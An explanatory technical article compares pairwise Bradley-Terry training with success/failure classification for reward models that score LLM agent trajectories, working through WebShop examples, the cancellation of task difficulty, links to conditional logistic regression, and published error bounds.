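# Pairwise Bradley-Terry training versus success/failure classification for reward models that score LLM agent trajectories

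## What a trajectory reward model is and the two ways to train it

A trajectory reward model takes the record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and returns a single score, which should be higher for better attempts. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several attempts, guide a search through possible actions, or train the agent. There are two common ways to train such a model. In pairwise training, the model receives two attempts at the same task and learns to score the better one higher. In classification training, it receives individual attempts labeled as successes or failures and learns to predict the label. Pairwise training usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which is why it is called "Bradley-Terry training".

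### Agents, trajectories and outcome checks

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts in a loop on an environment, such as a website or a command line. The model writes an action, and ordinary software carries it out and returns an observation, typically the text of the resulting page or the output of the command. The observation goes into the model's input, and the model writes its next action.

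For example, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products scraped from Amazon, and collected 12,087 written instructions describing something to buy. *MELLON* (2026), a paper on agents for online navigation, still uses it as its benchmark. An agent in WebShop has only two kinds of action. It types a query on the search page, and on every other page it clicks a product title, an option such as size or colour, or the "Buy" button, which ends the attempt.

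*ReAct* (2022), a paper on agents that write out their reasoning between actions, shows two attempts at the same WebShop instruction, a request for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. Both attempts start with the same search and get the same results. In the first, the agent clicks the top result, a 100-pack of fruit crisps at $85, and buys it without choosing a flavour. In the second, the agent notes that the top result has the wrong flavour, opens a different product listed at $12.99, selects "apple cinnamon" and the pack of 16, and buys that. WebShop scored the first purchase 0.125 and the second 1.0.

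A trajectory is the full record of one such attempt, including the instruction, any written reasoning, and each action and observation. In these two examples, the reasoning is recorded as a "think" action, to which the shop replies "OK". Shopping trajectories are short, but programming trajectories are far longer. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected successful programming trajectories that averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

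The numbers 0.125 and 1.0 come from an outcome check, a program that looks at how an attempt ended and grades it. WebShop's check compares the purchased product with the request:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit (1 or 0)}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward when the agent buys an obviously different type of product. For example, a request for black-and-blue sneakers that are waterproof, soft-soled and under $90 contains two attributes, one option and a price, so the denominator is 4, and an agent that buys suitable sneakers in the wrong colour gets a reward of 3/4. Yao and colleagues count an attempt as a success only when $r$ is exactly 1, so the wrong-coloured sneakers are a failure, as are the $85 crisps. Other environments use different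 checks. For software tasks, Pan and colleagues run the project's unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves correctly, on the agent's final code.

Developers need a reward model for tasks that have no outcome check. A check works only because the builders of the environment hold the answer key. WebShop has a list of required attributes that is hidden from the agent, but a real shop has no such list for a customer's request. So developers run the outcome check where they have one, use its results as training labels, and rely on the reward model where they have none. *ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that trains reward models for agents without human labels, starts from the premise that in most agent applications "evaluation is easier than generation". For example, telling whether a finished purchase fits the request is easier than finding the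 product among a million others.

### From a language model to a score

Most reward models are themselves language models with a small alteration. A language model turns its input into a long vector of numbers at each token, and a last layer converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token. To get a score instead, developers attach a layer with a single output:

$$s = w \cdot z + b$$

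Here $z$ is the vector at the final token, after the model has processed the task and the whole trajectory. Training sets the weight vector $w$ and the constant $b$, and usually adjusts the underlying language model too. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models from human feedback, describes this linear layer as the most common design. Chen and colleagues add one to VILA, a model that accepts images as well as text, so their reward model can use screenshots of the shop.

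Pan and colleagues keep the original last layer and train the model to answer with a word. After the trajectory, the next token should be YES if the attempt succeeded and NO if it failed. At the time of use they take the log probabilities of the two words, $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$, and compute

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. This looks like a different kind of model, but the difference is small. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}$ gives $p = \sigma(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity $\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}$ is a linear function of the same vector $z$. It is a score like any other, and the YES/NO design mostly saves the developer from adding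 a new layer. What separates reward models from one another more deeply is the loss, the quantity that training makes small.

### The two losses

The classification target uses single trajectories. Each has a label $y$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The sigmoid turns the score into a predicted probability of success, and the loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\,y \log \sigma(s) \;-\; (1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(s)\bigr)$$

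Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each trajectory. If the trajectory succeeded, the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of success, and if it failed, the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of failure. The loss is therefore close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right outcome and large when it confidently predicts the wrong one.

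The pairwise target needs a matched pair: two trajectories for the same task, one labelled better than the other. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each item a positive strength $\pi$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ to $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. A reward model's score can be negative, so one writes each strength as $\pi = e^{s}$. With $s^+$ for the score of the better trajectory and $s^-$ for that of the worse one, the probability that the better one wins becomes

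$$\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s^+-s^-)}} = \sigma(s^+-s^-)$$

and the loss is minus its logarithm:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(s^+ - s^-)$$

Some papers write the same thing as $\log(1+e^{s^- - s^+})$.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the banana-chip purchase a score of 2 and the $85 crisps a score of 1. For the chips, $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, and the classification loss is $-\log 0.881 = 0.127$. For the crisps, $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, so the predicted chance of failure is 0.269, and the loss is $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$. The average classification loss is 0.720. The pairwise loss uses only the difference between the scores, $2-1=1$, and is $-\log \sigma(1) = -\log 0.731 = 0.313$. The table repeats the calculation for two other pairs of scores.

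| Score of right purchase | Score of wrong purchase | Classification loss, right | Classification loss, wrong | Classification loss, average | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.127 | 1.313 | 0.720 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 1.220 | 1.313 |

Lowering both scores by 1.5, from 2 and 1 to 0.5 and −0.5, reduces the classification loss by a third, because the model no longer gives the crisps a 73% chance of being what the customer wanted. The pairwise loss stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the scores. For the same reason, the constant $b$ in the linear layer cancels out and receives no training signal. Both losses rise sharply when the wrong purchase gets the higher score, as in the last row.

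The slope of each loss determines how strongly training pushes a score up or down. With the chips scored 2 and the crisps 1, the classification loss pushes the crisps' score down with a slope of 0.73 and the chips' score up with a slope of only 0.12, because the chips already have a high predicted probability of success. The pairwise loss pushes the two scores apart with equal slopes of 0.27. Classification training therefore fits a success probability for each trajectory separately, while pairwise training fits the score gap between trajectories for the same task.

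### What developers do with the score

In best-of-N selection, the agent makes N separate attempts at a task and the developer keeps the trajectory with the highest score. In search, a program explores a tree of possible actions and uses the reward model's scores to decide which branches to extend. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring trajectories more likely.

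Best-of-N selection is the simplest of these and the easiest to measure. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Pan and colleagues' agent solved 20.6% with a single attempt per issue and 32.0% when their YES/NO model chose among 16 attempts. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of the issues, so a perfect reward model would have gained about eleven more points. A better training target might recover some of that gap.

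### Where the two targets came from

According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo first documented the pairwise formula in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Its central assumption is that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Human preferences may not follow this rule, but it allows a single number per item to summarise a whole set of comparisons.

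*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the Bradley-Terry formula to trajectories, in order to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots without access to a reward function. Human judges watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and the sum of the rewards in a clip was its score. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss fitted these scores to the judges' choices. The agent was then trained on the learned reward with reinforcement learning, while the judges kept comparing new clips. The agents learned complex behaviour with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment.

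Christiano and colleagues let judges declare a tie, which split the label evenly between the two clips. Their loss also allowed for a 10% chance that a judge had answered at random, so that one careless click could not count as overwhelming evidence. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards (the constant that cancels in the table above), so the team normalized the rewards to an average of zero before using them.

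Success/failure classification entered language-model work through math problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, labeled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to output the probability that a solution was correct. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and kept the one the verifier scored highest, which is best-of-N selection with N = 100. On their full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. They also noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and are still labeled correct, a problem that carries over to agent trajectories.

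That verifier differs from the textbook classifier in two ways. First, it predicted the final label after every token of the solution, and this version eventually beat one that predicted only at the end. Second, its default loss was mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and label, instead of cross-entropy. Cobbe and colleagues found that switching to cross-entropy had a negligible effect, and both losses reach their minimum at the true probability of success.

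### "Classification" in the literature

Research on LLM agents uses both methods, but the terminology is muddled. Pan and colleagues follow Cobbe and colleagues in training a success/failure classifier. Chen and colleagues describe reward-model training as "a binary classification problem" with a cross-entropy loss, but their formula, $-\log\sigma(s^+-s^-)$, is the Bradley-Terry loss. The description is defensible because the model classifies which of two trajectories is better, and the Bradley-Terry loss is exactly the cross-entropy of that decision. However, a reader of the main text alone could easily mistake this model for one that predicts whether a single trajectory succeeded. Chen and colleagues also train a model of that kind, with targets of 1 and 0, and report it separately in an appendix as an alternative to their main method.

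Success/failure labels can also cause confusion, because pairwise training can use them too. One of the WebShop training pairs in *ARMAP* concerns a request for two 4-ohm, 6-watt speaker units under $50. The agent buys a matching pair for $28.36 in the good trajectory and 20-watt units for $42.66 in the bad one. The labels record success and failure, but the training is pairwise. Lambert traces much of the confusion over "outcome reward model", a common name for success/failure classifiers, to papers that trained on correct/incorrect pairs in this way. He classes such models as Bradley-Terry. The formula reliably distinguishes the two methods, whatever name a paper uses. A success/failure classifier applies the sigmoid to one trajectory's score, while pairwise training applies it to the difference between two trajectories' scores.

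## What each target estimates and what it discards

An agent's attempt can fail because the agent worked badly or because the task was hard. Both affect the success/failure label, so a classifier that predicts the label has to account for both. Pairwise Bradley-Terry training on attempts at the same task uses only the difference between their scores, so any difficulty term they share cancels exactly.

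### How the task offset cancels

Write $x$ for the task and $\tau$ for a trajectory, and let the chance that the attempt succeeded be

$$P(\text{success} \mid x, \tau) = \sigma\bigl(b(x) + r(x,\tau)\bigr)$$

Here $b(x)$ is the task offset, which is the same for every attempt at the task and is low when the task is hard. $r(x,\tau)$ is what the particular attempt adds or subtracts. (These are different from the constant $b$ in the linear layer and WebShop's reward $r$.) The formula assumes very little, because any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 is the sigmoid of exactly one number, its log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $b + r$ splits that number in two.

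The probability assigned to a finished attempt describes the uncertainty that remains after reading its record. A reader often can't be sure whether the attempt succeeded, because hidden unit tests or a hidden list of product attributes decide the outcome.

Now take two independent attempts at one task, with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. The chance that only the first succeeded is $p_1(1-p_2)$, and the chance that only the second succeeded is $p_2(1-p_1)$. Given that exactly one of them succeeded, the chance that it was the first is

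$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}$$

Divide top and bottom by $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Each probability then turns into the odds of success, $\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equal $e^{b+r}$:

$$\frac{e^{b+r_1}}{e^{b+r_1}+e^{b+r_2}} = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The factor $e^{b}$ occurs in every term, so it cancels.

The result is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each attempt's strength equal to its odds of success. With success labels and independent attempts, the formula follows from the rules of probability. It doesn't require the doubtful assumption that odds multiply, which it needs when used to describe human preferences. Menon and Williamson prove the same relation in *Bayes-Optimal Scorers for Bipartite Ranking*, as a general lemma about pairs of one positive and one negative example.

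Suppose one attempt has $r = 1$ and another has $r = 0$, first on a hard task and then on an easy one.

| Task | Offset $b$ | Success chance, $r=1$ | Success chance, $r=0$ | Chance that exactly one succeeds | Chance that it is the one with $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | −3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

A classifier has to get four different probabilities right here. A pairwise model has to get one gap right, and the gap is the same on both tasks. (The two equal values of 0.16 are a coincidence of the chosen offsets.)

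### Matched pairs in medical statistics

Epidemiologists call this calculation conditional logistic regression. Norman Breslow, Nicholas Day and colleagues devised it in 1978, and it is mainly used in matched case-control studies, which pair each person who has a disease with one or more similar people who don't. *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* (Avalos, Pouyes and colleagues, 2015) sets out the derivation and applies the method to prescription drugs and road safety. The analysis compares the medication a driver took just before a crash with what the same driver took in other periods, so anything constant about the driver drops out. For a reward model, the task corresponds to the driver and the attempts correspond to the periods.

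Avalos and colleagues give each matched set its own baseline odds, then eliminate these baselines by conditioning on the set having exactly one case. When each set has one case and one control, this reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between their measurements, with no constant term and every outcome equal to 1. A Bradley-Terry reward model is the same regression with a neural network in place of the weighted sum of the measurements.

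Statisticians eliminate the baselines because estimating them can bias the result. In a study with two people per set, each new pair adds a new baseline, so the number of unknowns grows as fast as the data, and the fitted odds ratio tends to the square of the correct one. By the same arithmetic, a model that fitted a free offset to every two-attempt task would estimate a log-odds gap of 2 where the true gap is 1. Success/failure classifiers avoid this bias because they predict a task's difficulty from its text instead of fitting a free offset for each task. That prediction can still be wrong, as a later example shows.

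### The missing zero point

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states as a proposition that adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. The added term cancels out of the loss, so training can't recover it. We saw earlier that both banana-chip scores can be lowered by 1.5 without changing the loss, and the proposition adds that the shift can be different for every task. A pairwise model could add 5 to all its scores on shopping tasks and subtract 40 from all its scores on programming tasks, and its training loss would be the same. Statisticians call such a shift non-identifiable because no amount of this kind of data can determine its value.

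A trained pairwise model has some offset in its scores on each task, which depends on its starting weights and on how it generalises across tasks. The loss doesn't push that offset towards the task's real difficulty. An attempt that scores 3 on one task therefore isn't necessarily more likely to have succeeded than an attempt that scores 1 on another, and a rule such as "accept anything above 2" can correspond to a different probability of success on each task.

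*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the lack of a trustworthy acceptance threshold as a key limitation of Bradley-Terry reward models. To address this, it adds "good", "normal" and "bad" labels to the preference data for a different kind of reward model, which predicts a distribution over ratings. Across four model sizes, the extra labels changed the average benchmark score by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. Those benchmarks mainly test whether a model ranks the better response higher, so a small change would be expected if absolute quality and relative order are largely separate information.

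*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer for any application that needs a probability. If score offsets vary arbitrarily between tasks, a single curve from score to probability would not be enough, and the layer would also need information about the task.

This matters a great deal to a developer who has one finished purchase and must decide whether to show it to the customer or have the agent try again. It doesn't matter for best-of-N selection, because all the candidates share a task.

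### Counting labels and pairs

The two targets also yield different amounts of training data from the same attempts. Suppose an agent makes 10 attempts at each of three tasks and succeeds 0, 5 and 9 times. Every success can form a pair with every failure at the same task.

| Task | Successes | Failures | Labels for a classifier | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
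| C | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 30 | 34 |

The 25 pairs from task B all come from the same ten labels, so the 34 pairs do not amount to more data than the 30 labels. All nine pairs from task C contain the same failed trajectory. If the outcome check had marked that trajectory as a failure by mistake, all nine pairs would be spurious, whereas the classifier would receive one wrong label out of ten.

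Task A yields no pairs because none of its attempts succeeded. In general, the probability of a task's labels is the probability of getting that number of successes times the probability that these particular attempts succeeded, given that number. The offset $b$ affects only the first factor. In the hard task from the earlier example, if the attempt with $r=1$ succeeded and the other failed, their classification losses at the true probabilities add up to 2.176. Up to rounding, 1.862 of this comes from exactly one attempt succeeding and 0.313 from it being the better one. Pairwise training keeps only the 0.313. On task A, knowing that there were zero successes already determines every label, so the second factor is 1, its logarithm is 0, and pairwise training learns nothing from the task.

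(With more than two attempts, the exact conditional likelihood compares the observed set of successes with every other set of the same size. Task B has 252 such sets. Training on separate pairs avoids that sum, at the price of counting the same trajectory several times.)

Political scientists have argued about the same loss of data. Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect*, discusses regressions that give each group of observations its own intercept. With these intercepts, logistic regression drops every group whose outcomes are all zeros or all ones. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018), a longer treatment of the problem, cites an analysis of military disputes between states in which 93% of the data was dropped this way. Beck shows that ordinary linear regression offers no real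 gain, though some researchers prefer it because it appears to keep those groups. A group with uniform outcomes has a slope of zero by definition, and linear regression averages these zeros with the slopes from the informative groups.

Beck's argument supports dropping task A if the only aim is to rank attempts at the same task. However, a reward model uses one network for all tasks, with no separate intercept for each, so a classifier can learn from task A even though all ten attempts failed. It may learn that trajectories ending on an error page tend to fail, which is useful on other tasks, but it may equally learn that trajectories on task A's website tend to fail, which doesn't help it rank attempts there.

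Pairing also changes which tasks dominate the training set. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, a task yields $n(n-1)p(1-p)$ pairs on average. Ten attempts give 22.5 pairs at a 50% success rate but only 4.3 at 5%. At 5%, there is also a 60% chance that the task yields no pairs. Unless the developer caps the number of pairs per task, tasks of medium difficulty will make up most of the data.

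The following table lists what each target keeps when both use success labels from the same attempts.

| Information | Classification target | Pairwise target |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Kept, as part of every score | Cancels |
| Absolute level of a single attempt | Kept, as a probability of success | Lost; only gaps within a task have meaning |
| Tasks where all attempts succeeded or all failed | Kept, one label per attempt | Lost, since they yield no pairs |
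| Order of a success over a failure at the same task | Kept | Kept |
| Order among attempts with the same outcome | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

### Where the pairs come from

The 34 pairs can be generated from the 30 labels, but the labels can't be recovered from the pairs because task A doesn't appear in any of them. Pairs built from success labels therefore add no information to the labels. If pairwise training on such pairs beats classification on the same trajectories, the gain must come from how the loss fits the model, for instance because the model no longer has to predict task difficulty. That can be a real advantage when data is limited.

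Pairs built from a graded outcome check can preserve differences between failures that success labels discard. In the WebShop example of black-and-blue waterproof sneakers, a purchase in the wrong colour earns 0.75, and one that is also not waterproof earns 0.5. Both count as failures, so they get the same success label, but a pair built from the grades ranks the first above the second. If all ten attempts at task A had different grades, the task would yield 45 pairs instead of none.

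*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg et al., 2026) trains a reward model for robot arms with the pairwise logistic loss, though the model scores camera images of single moments rather than whole trajectories. The training data come from 24 simulated tasks whose reward functions give a graded value at every moment. Krack and colleagues left out pairs with equal rewards because these express no preference. The 770 recorded runs contain 169,018 distinct moments, enough to form more than 900 million pairs. On separately collected data, the model ordered over 80% of pairs correctly when the normalized rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7. The team chose a pairwise loss partly because reward functions for different tasks use different scales, which don't affect comparisons within one task.

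But pairing also discards the size of the difference between two grades. A pair with grades of 0.75 and 0.5 trains the model in the same way as a pair with grades of 0.75 and 0, while a model trained to predict the grade itself would keep the difference. A fair comparison of the two targets therefore has to use the grades for both. Comparing graded pairs with success labels alone tests the data as much as the loss. The same caution applies to pairs from human or LLM judges, who can rank two failed attempts on grounds that success labels don't record.

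### Why both targets lead to the same order, given enough data

With unlimited training data and a network that can represent any scoring function, minimizing the classification loss makes the predicted probability equal the true one, so the score is $b(x) + r(x,\tau)$. Minimizing the pairwise loss makes the score gap between any two attempts at the same task equal $r_1 - r_2$, so the score is $r(x,\tau)$ plus an arbitrary constant for each task. Within a task, the two scores differ only by a constant, so they rank the attempts the same way and best-of-N selection picks the same one.

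The classifier and the pairwise model can rank attempts at different tasks in different orders. In the earlier example, the classifier scores the weaker attempt at the easy task 2 and the better attempt at the hard task −2. If the pairwise model's arbitrary constants for both tasks were zero, it would score these attempts 0 and 1, reversing the order.

Learning theorists have studied this question as bipartite ranking, the problem of scoring positive examples above negative ones. They usually measure performance by AUC, the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) proves that minimising the pairwise logistic loss leads to the best possible AUC in the limit of infinite data, and that the best scorers are exactly those that order examples by their probability of being positive. Minimising the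 hinge loss, another popular convex loss on score differences, does not guarantee the best possible AUC even in that limit.

*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking* (2012) bounds a scorer's shortfall in ranking by its shortfall on ordinary single-example losses, including the logistic loss, so a good enough classifier must also rank well. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) points out that ranking is arguably easier than estimating success probabilities, because knowing those probabilities is enough to rank the examples. These theorems are about a single pool of examples, so applying them to best-of-N selection requires treating the attempts at each task as a separate pool.

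Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt, and they argue that comparisons across prompts can be better. They reason that annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ widely in quality, as responses to different prompts tend to do. In one of their calculations, annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly, and 84% when the variance in quality is ten times as large.

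This point applies poorly to success labels, though it is sensible for human preference data, because an outcome check doesn't become more accurate when the two attempts are further apart. When the pair spans two tasks, the probability also becomes $\sigma(b_1 - b_2 + r_1 - r_2)$, so it again depends on task difficulty, which matching had removed. Pairing a success on an easy task with a failure on a hard one teaches the model mostly about the tasks.

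### When the task's difficulty is hidden

The agreement on order also requires that the model can infer the task's difficulty from its input. Suppose half of a set of software issues are easy ($b = 3$) and half are hard ($b = -3$), and the issue text gives no hint which is which. For simplicity, let the model's only input be the length of an attempt. On any given issue, a long attempt is slightly better than a short one ($r = 0.5$ against $r = 0$), perhaps because the agent tested its work. But agents also struggle for longer on hard issues, so 80% of long attempts come from hard issues and 80% of short attempts from easy ones.

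The overall success rate of long attempts is then

$$0.8\,\sigma(-2.5) + 0.2\,\sigma(3.5) = 0.25$$

and that of short attempts is

$$0.2\,\sigma(-3) + 0.8\,\sigma(3) = 0.77$$

A perfect classifier with unlimited data would output these numbers. Best-of-N selection using its scores would choose the short attempt every time, even though the long one is more likely to be right on every issue. A pairwise model comparing long and short attempts at the same issue would estimate that, when only one succeeds, it is the long one $\sigma(0.5) = 62\%$ of the time. Any offset shared by both attempts cancels, including one that nobody can observe.

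How much this matters depends on how well the model can infer difficulty from its input. Kuo, Duan and Grady (2018), in *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?*, simulated a medical study in which the nuisance variable, age, was fully observed. They matched patients and controls by age and compared conditional logistic regression with ordinary logistic regression that included age as a variable. When the average ages of people exposed and not exposed to the risk factor differed by 5 or 10 years, both methods estimated the effect to within 5%. When they differed by 20 years, ordinary regression consistently underestimated the effect by more than 5%, and conditional regression was still within 5%.

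Ordinary regression adjusts well for an observed nuisance variable, as long as that variable isn't too strongly correlated with the variable of interest. A patient's age is a single number in a file, but the difficulty of a software issue is much harder to measure, and a classifier that misjudges it is closer to the example with the long and short attempts.

### When the trajectory settles the outcome

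The derivation assumed that success probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, which isn't quite true for many agent tasks. The final code either passes the tests or fails them, and a careful enough reader of the whole record could often work out which. In that case the true probability is 0 or 1, so the log-odds are infinite and no finite value of $r$ fits.

Once a reward model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. A gap of 1 between the two scores in a pair gives a loss of 0.313, a gap of 5 gives 0.0067, and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005. The same holds for the classification loss once the model puts every training example on the correct side of zero. Neither loss then has a minimum, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until the developer stops it or a penalty on large weights limits their growth. As a result, the size of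 a gap depends much more on how long training ran than on how strong the evidence was.

Sun and colleagues' theoretical bound on the error in an estimated reward gap contains the factor $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is a probability that one response beats the other. The factor is 4 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 101 when $p$ is 0.99, so they advise comparing responses that are fairly close in quality. These pairs give more information about the size of the gap than lopsided pairs, which mostly confirm an order that was already clear.

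*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that the sigmoid of a Bradley-Terry model's score is often near 0 or 1. Likely causes include the growth of scores during training and their arbitrary zero point. If two attempts score 12 and 10, the sigmoid of each is above 0.9999, although the gap of 2 implies only 88% confidence that the first is better. The paper corrects for this by centring the scores on a mean computed for each preference pair before applying the sigmoid.

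When outcomes are certain, the two targets also agree on less. Both still rank every success above every failure, but Gao and Zhou's condition on the best scorers applies only to examples whose probabilities differ, so it doesn't determine the order among successes. Two models with perfect accuracy could rank a clean patch and a sloppy but passing one in opposite orders. This does no harm in best-of-N selection if only passing the tests matters. In reinforcement learning, though, the agent will drift towards whichever kind of success the model happens to score higher.

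## When learning from differences gives smaller errors

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a classifier and a pairwise model rank the attempts at a task in the same order. Real training sets are limited, so the two methods can make errors of different sizes. Results from past experiments are mixed. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari tests, for example, neither training on preferences nor regression on numerical returns gave consistently better agents. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives when learning from differences gives smaller errors, for a simplified problem with numerical rewards and squared errors.

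### Two regressions on the same rewards

The training data consist of $N_x$ tasks with $N_a$ attempts at each, or $N = N_x N_a$ attempts in all. Every attempt has a numerical reward $R$, such as a WebShop grade, which may include random noise. The model fits a score $f$ to these rewards in one of two ways. Direct regression (which Lee and colleagues call "value regression") minimises the average over all attempts of

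$$\bigl(f(x,\tau) - R\bigr)^2$$

Difference regression takes two attempts at the same task and minimises the average over all such pairs of

$$\bigl((f_1 - f_2) - (R_1 - R_2)\bigr)^2$$

The two unsuitable pairs of sneakers in the earlier example earned rewards of 0.75 and 0.5. If the model scores them 0.9 and 0.7, the squared errors for direct regression are 0.0225 and 0.04. For difference regression, the predicted gap is 0.2 and the real gap is 0.25, so the squared error is 0.0025. Like Bradley-Terry training, difference regression depends on the model's scores only through the gap between them, but it also uses the size of the gap between the rewards.

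Learning from differences with a squared loss also doesn't require listing the pairs. Up to a constant factor, the loss is the variance of the model's errors within each task, so a program can subtract the task's average error from each attempt's error and square the result. For a task with 512 attempts, this replaces 130,816 pairs with 512 terms.

The central assumption is that the average reward has two parts:

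$$R^*(x,\tau) = f^*(x,\tau) + b^*(x)$$

The model must be able to represent $f^*$, the part that distinguishes attempts. The task offset $b^*$ can be any function of the task, even one the model can't represent. Lee and colleagues write $\varepsilon$ for the mean squared distance between the true reward and the closest function the model can represent. A model could capture every difference between attempts and still have a large $\varepsilon$ because it can't predict how hard the tasks are.

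Picking the best attempt at a task depends only on the differences between attempts' rewards, so Lee and colleagues subtract each task's average from both the predicted and the true rewards before measuring the error. A model that scores every attempt at a task 5 points too high has no error on this measure. A small error limits how much reward a developer loses by keeping the attempt with the highest score. If every kind of attempt that the model might favour makes up at least a tenth of the training attempts at each task, the average reward lost is at most six times the root mean squared error. Rarer kinds weaken this guarantee, because the model can misjudge them badly without much effect on its average error.

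### The two error bounds

Lee and colleagues start with the case where training picks the best-fitting model from a finite list of candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared error of direct regression is at most

$$2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{22F^2 + 4FR_{\max}}{N_x} + \frac{18\sigma^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

and that of difference regression, which needs at least two attempts per task, is at most

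$$\frac{8}{3}\left(\frac{7F^2}{N_x} + \frac{12\sigma^2 + 8FR_{\max}}{N}\right)\log\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

Here $F$ is the largest absolute score any candidate can give, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward noise, and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidates. The logarithm grows with the number of candidates and the certainty required.

The term $2\varepsilon$ appears only in the bound for direct regression, and it doesn't shrink with more data. It remains even if the whole mismatch comes from task offsets, which don't affect the order of attempts. In difference regression, the offsets cancel before training.

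For both methods, the terms with $F^2$ shrink only as the number of tasks grows, because more attempts at the same task give the model little information about other tasks. The noise terms with $\sigma^2$ shrink with the total number of attempts, since the noise is independent across attempts.

The methods also differ in the term with $FR_{\max}$. In direct regression, a task with an unusually high offset raises the rewards of all its attempts, so more attempts at that task don't average the offset out. Difference regression removes the offset, and $R_{\max}$ then matters only as a limit on the noise in a single reward, which averages out over attempts. This helps when rewards vary much more between tasks than within them, so that $R_{\max}$ is far larger than $F$.

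The table gives both bounds for 1,000 tasks with $F = 1$, $R_{\max} = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$. It leaves out $2\varepsilon$ and the logarithms, which are nearly equal.

| Attempts per task | Direct regression | Difference regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 0.021 |

Differencing gains most from repeated attempts. With two attempts per task, its bound is lower only if $2\varepsilon$ is large enough to make up the difference. These bounds are upper limits, and real errors may be far smaller, so the crossover in the table isn't a rule for choosing a target. The bounds are also useless as numerical predictions for a language model, because the natural logarithm of the number of candidates is about 22 billion for a model with a billion 32-bit weights. The formulas are useful because they separate errors that more tasks can fix, errors that more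 attempts can fix, and errors that no amount of data can fix.

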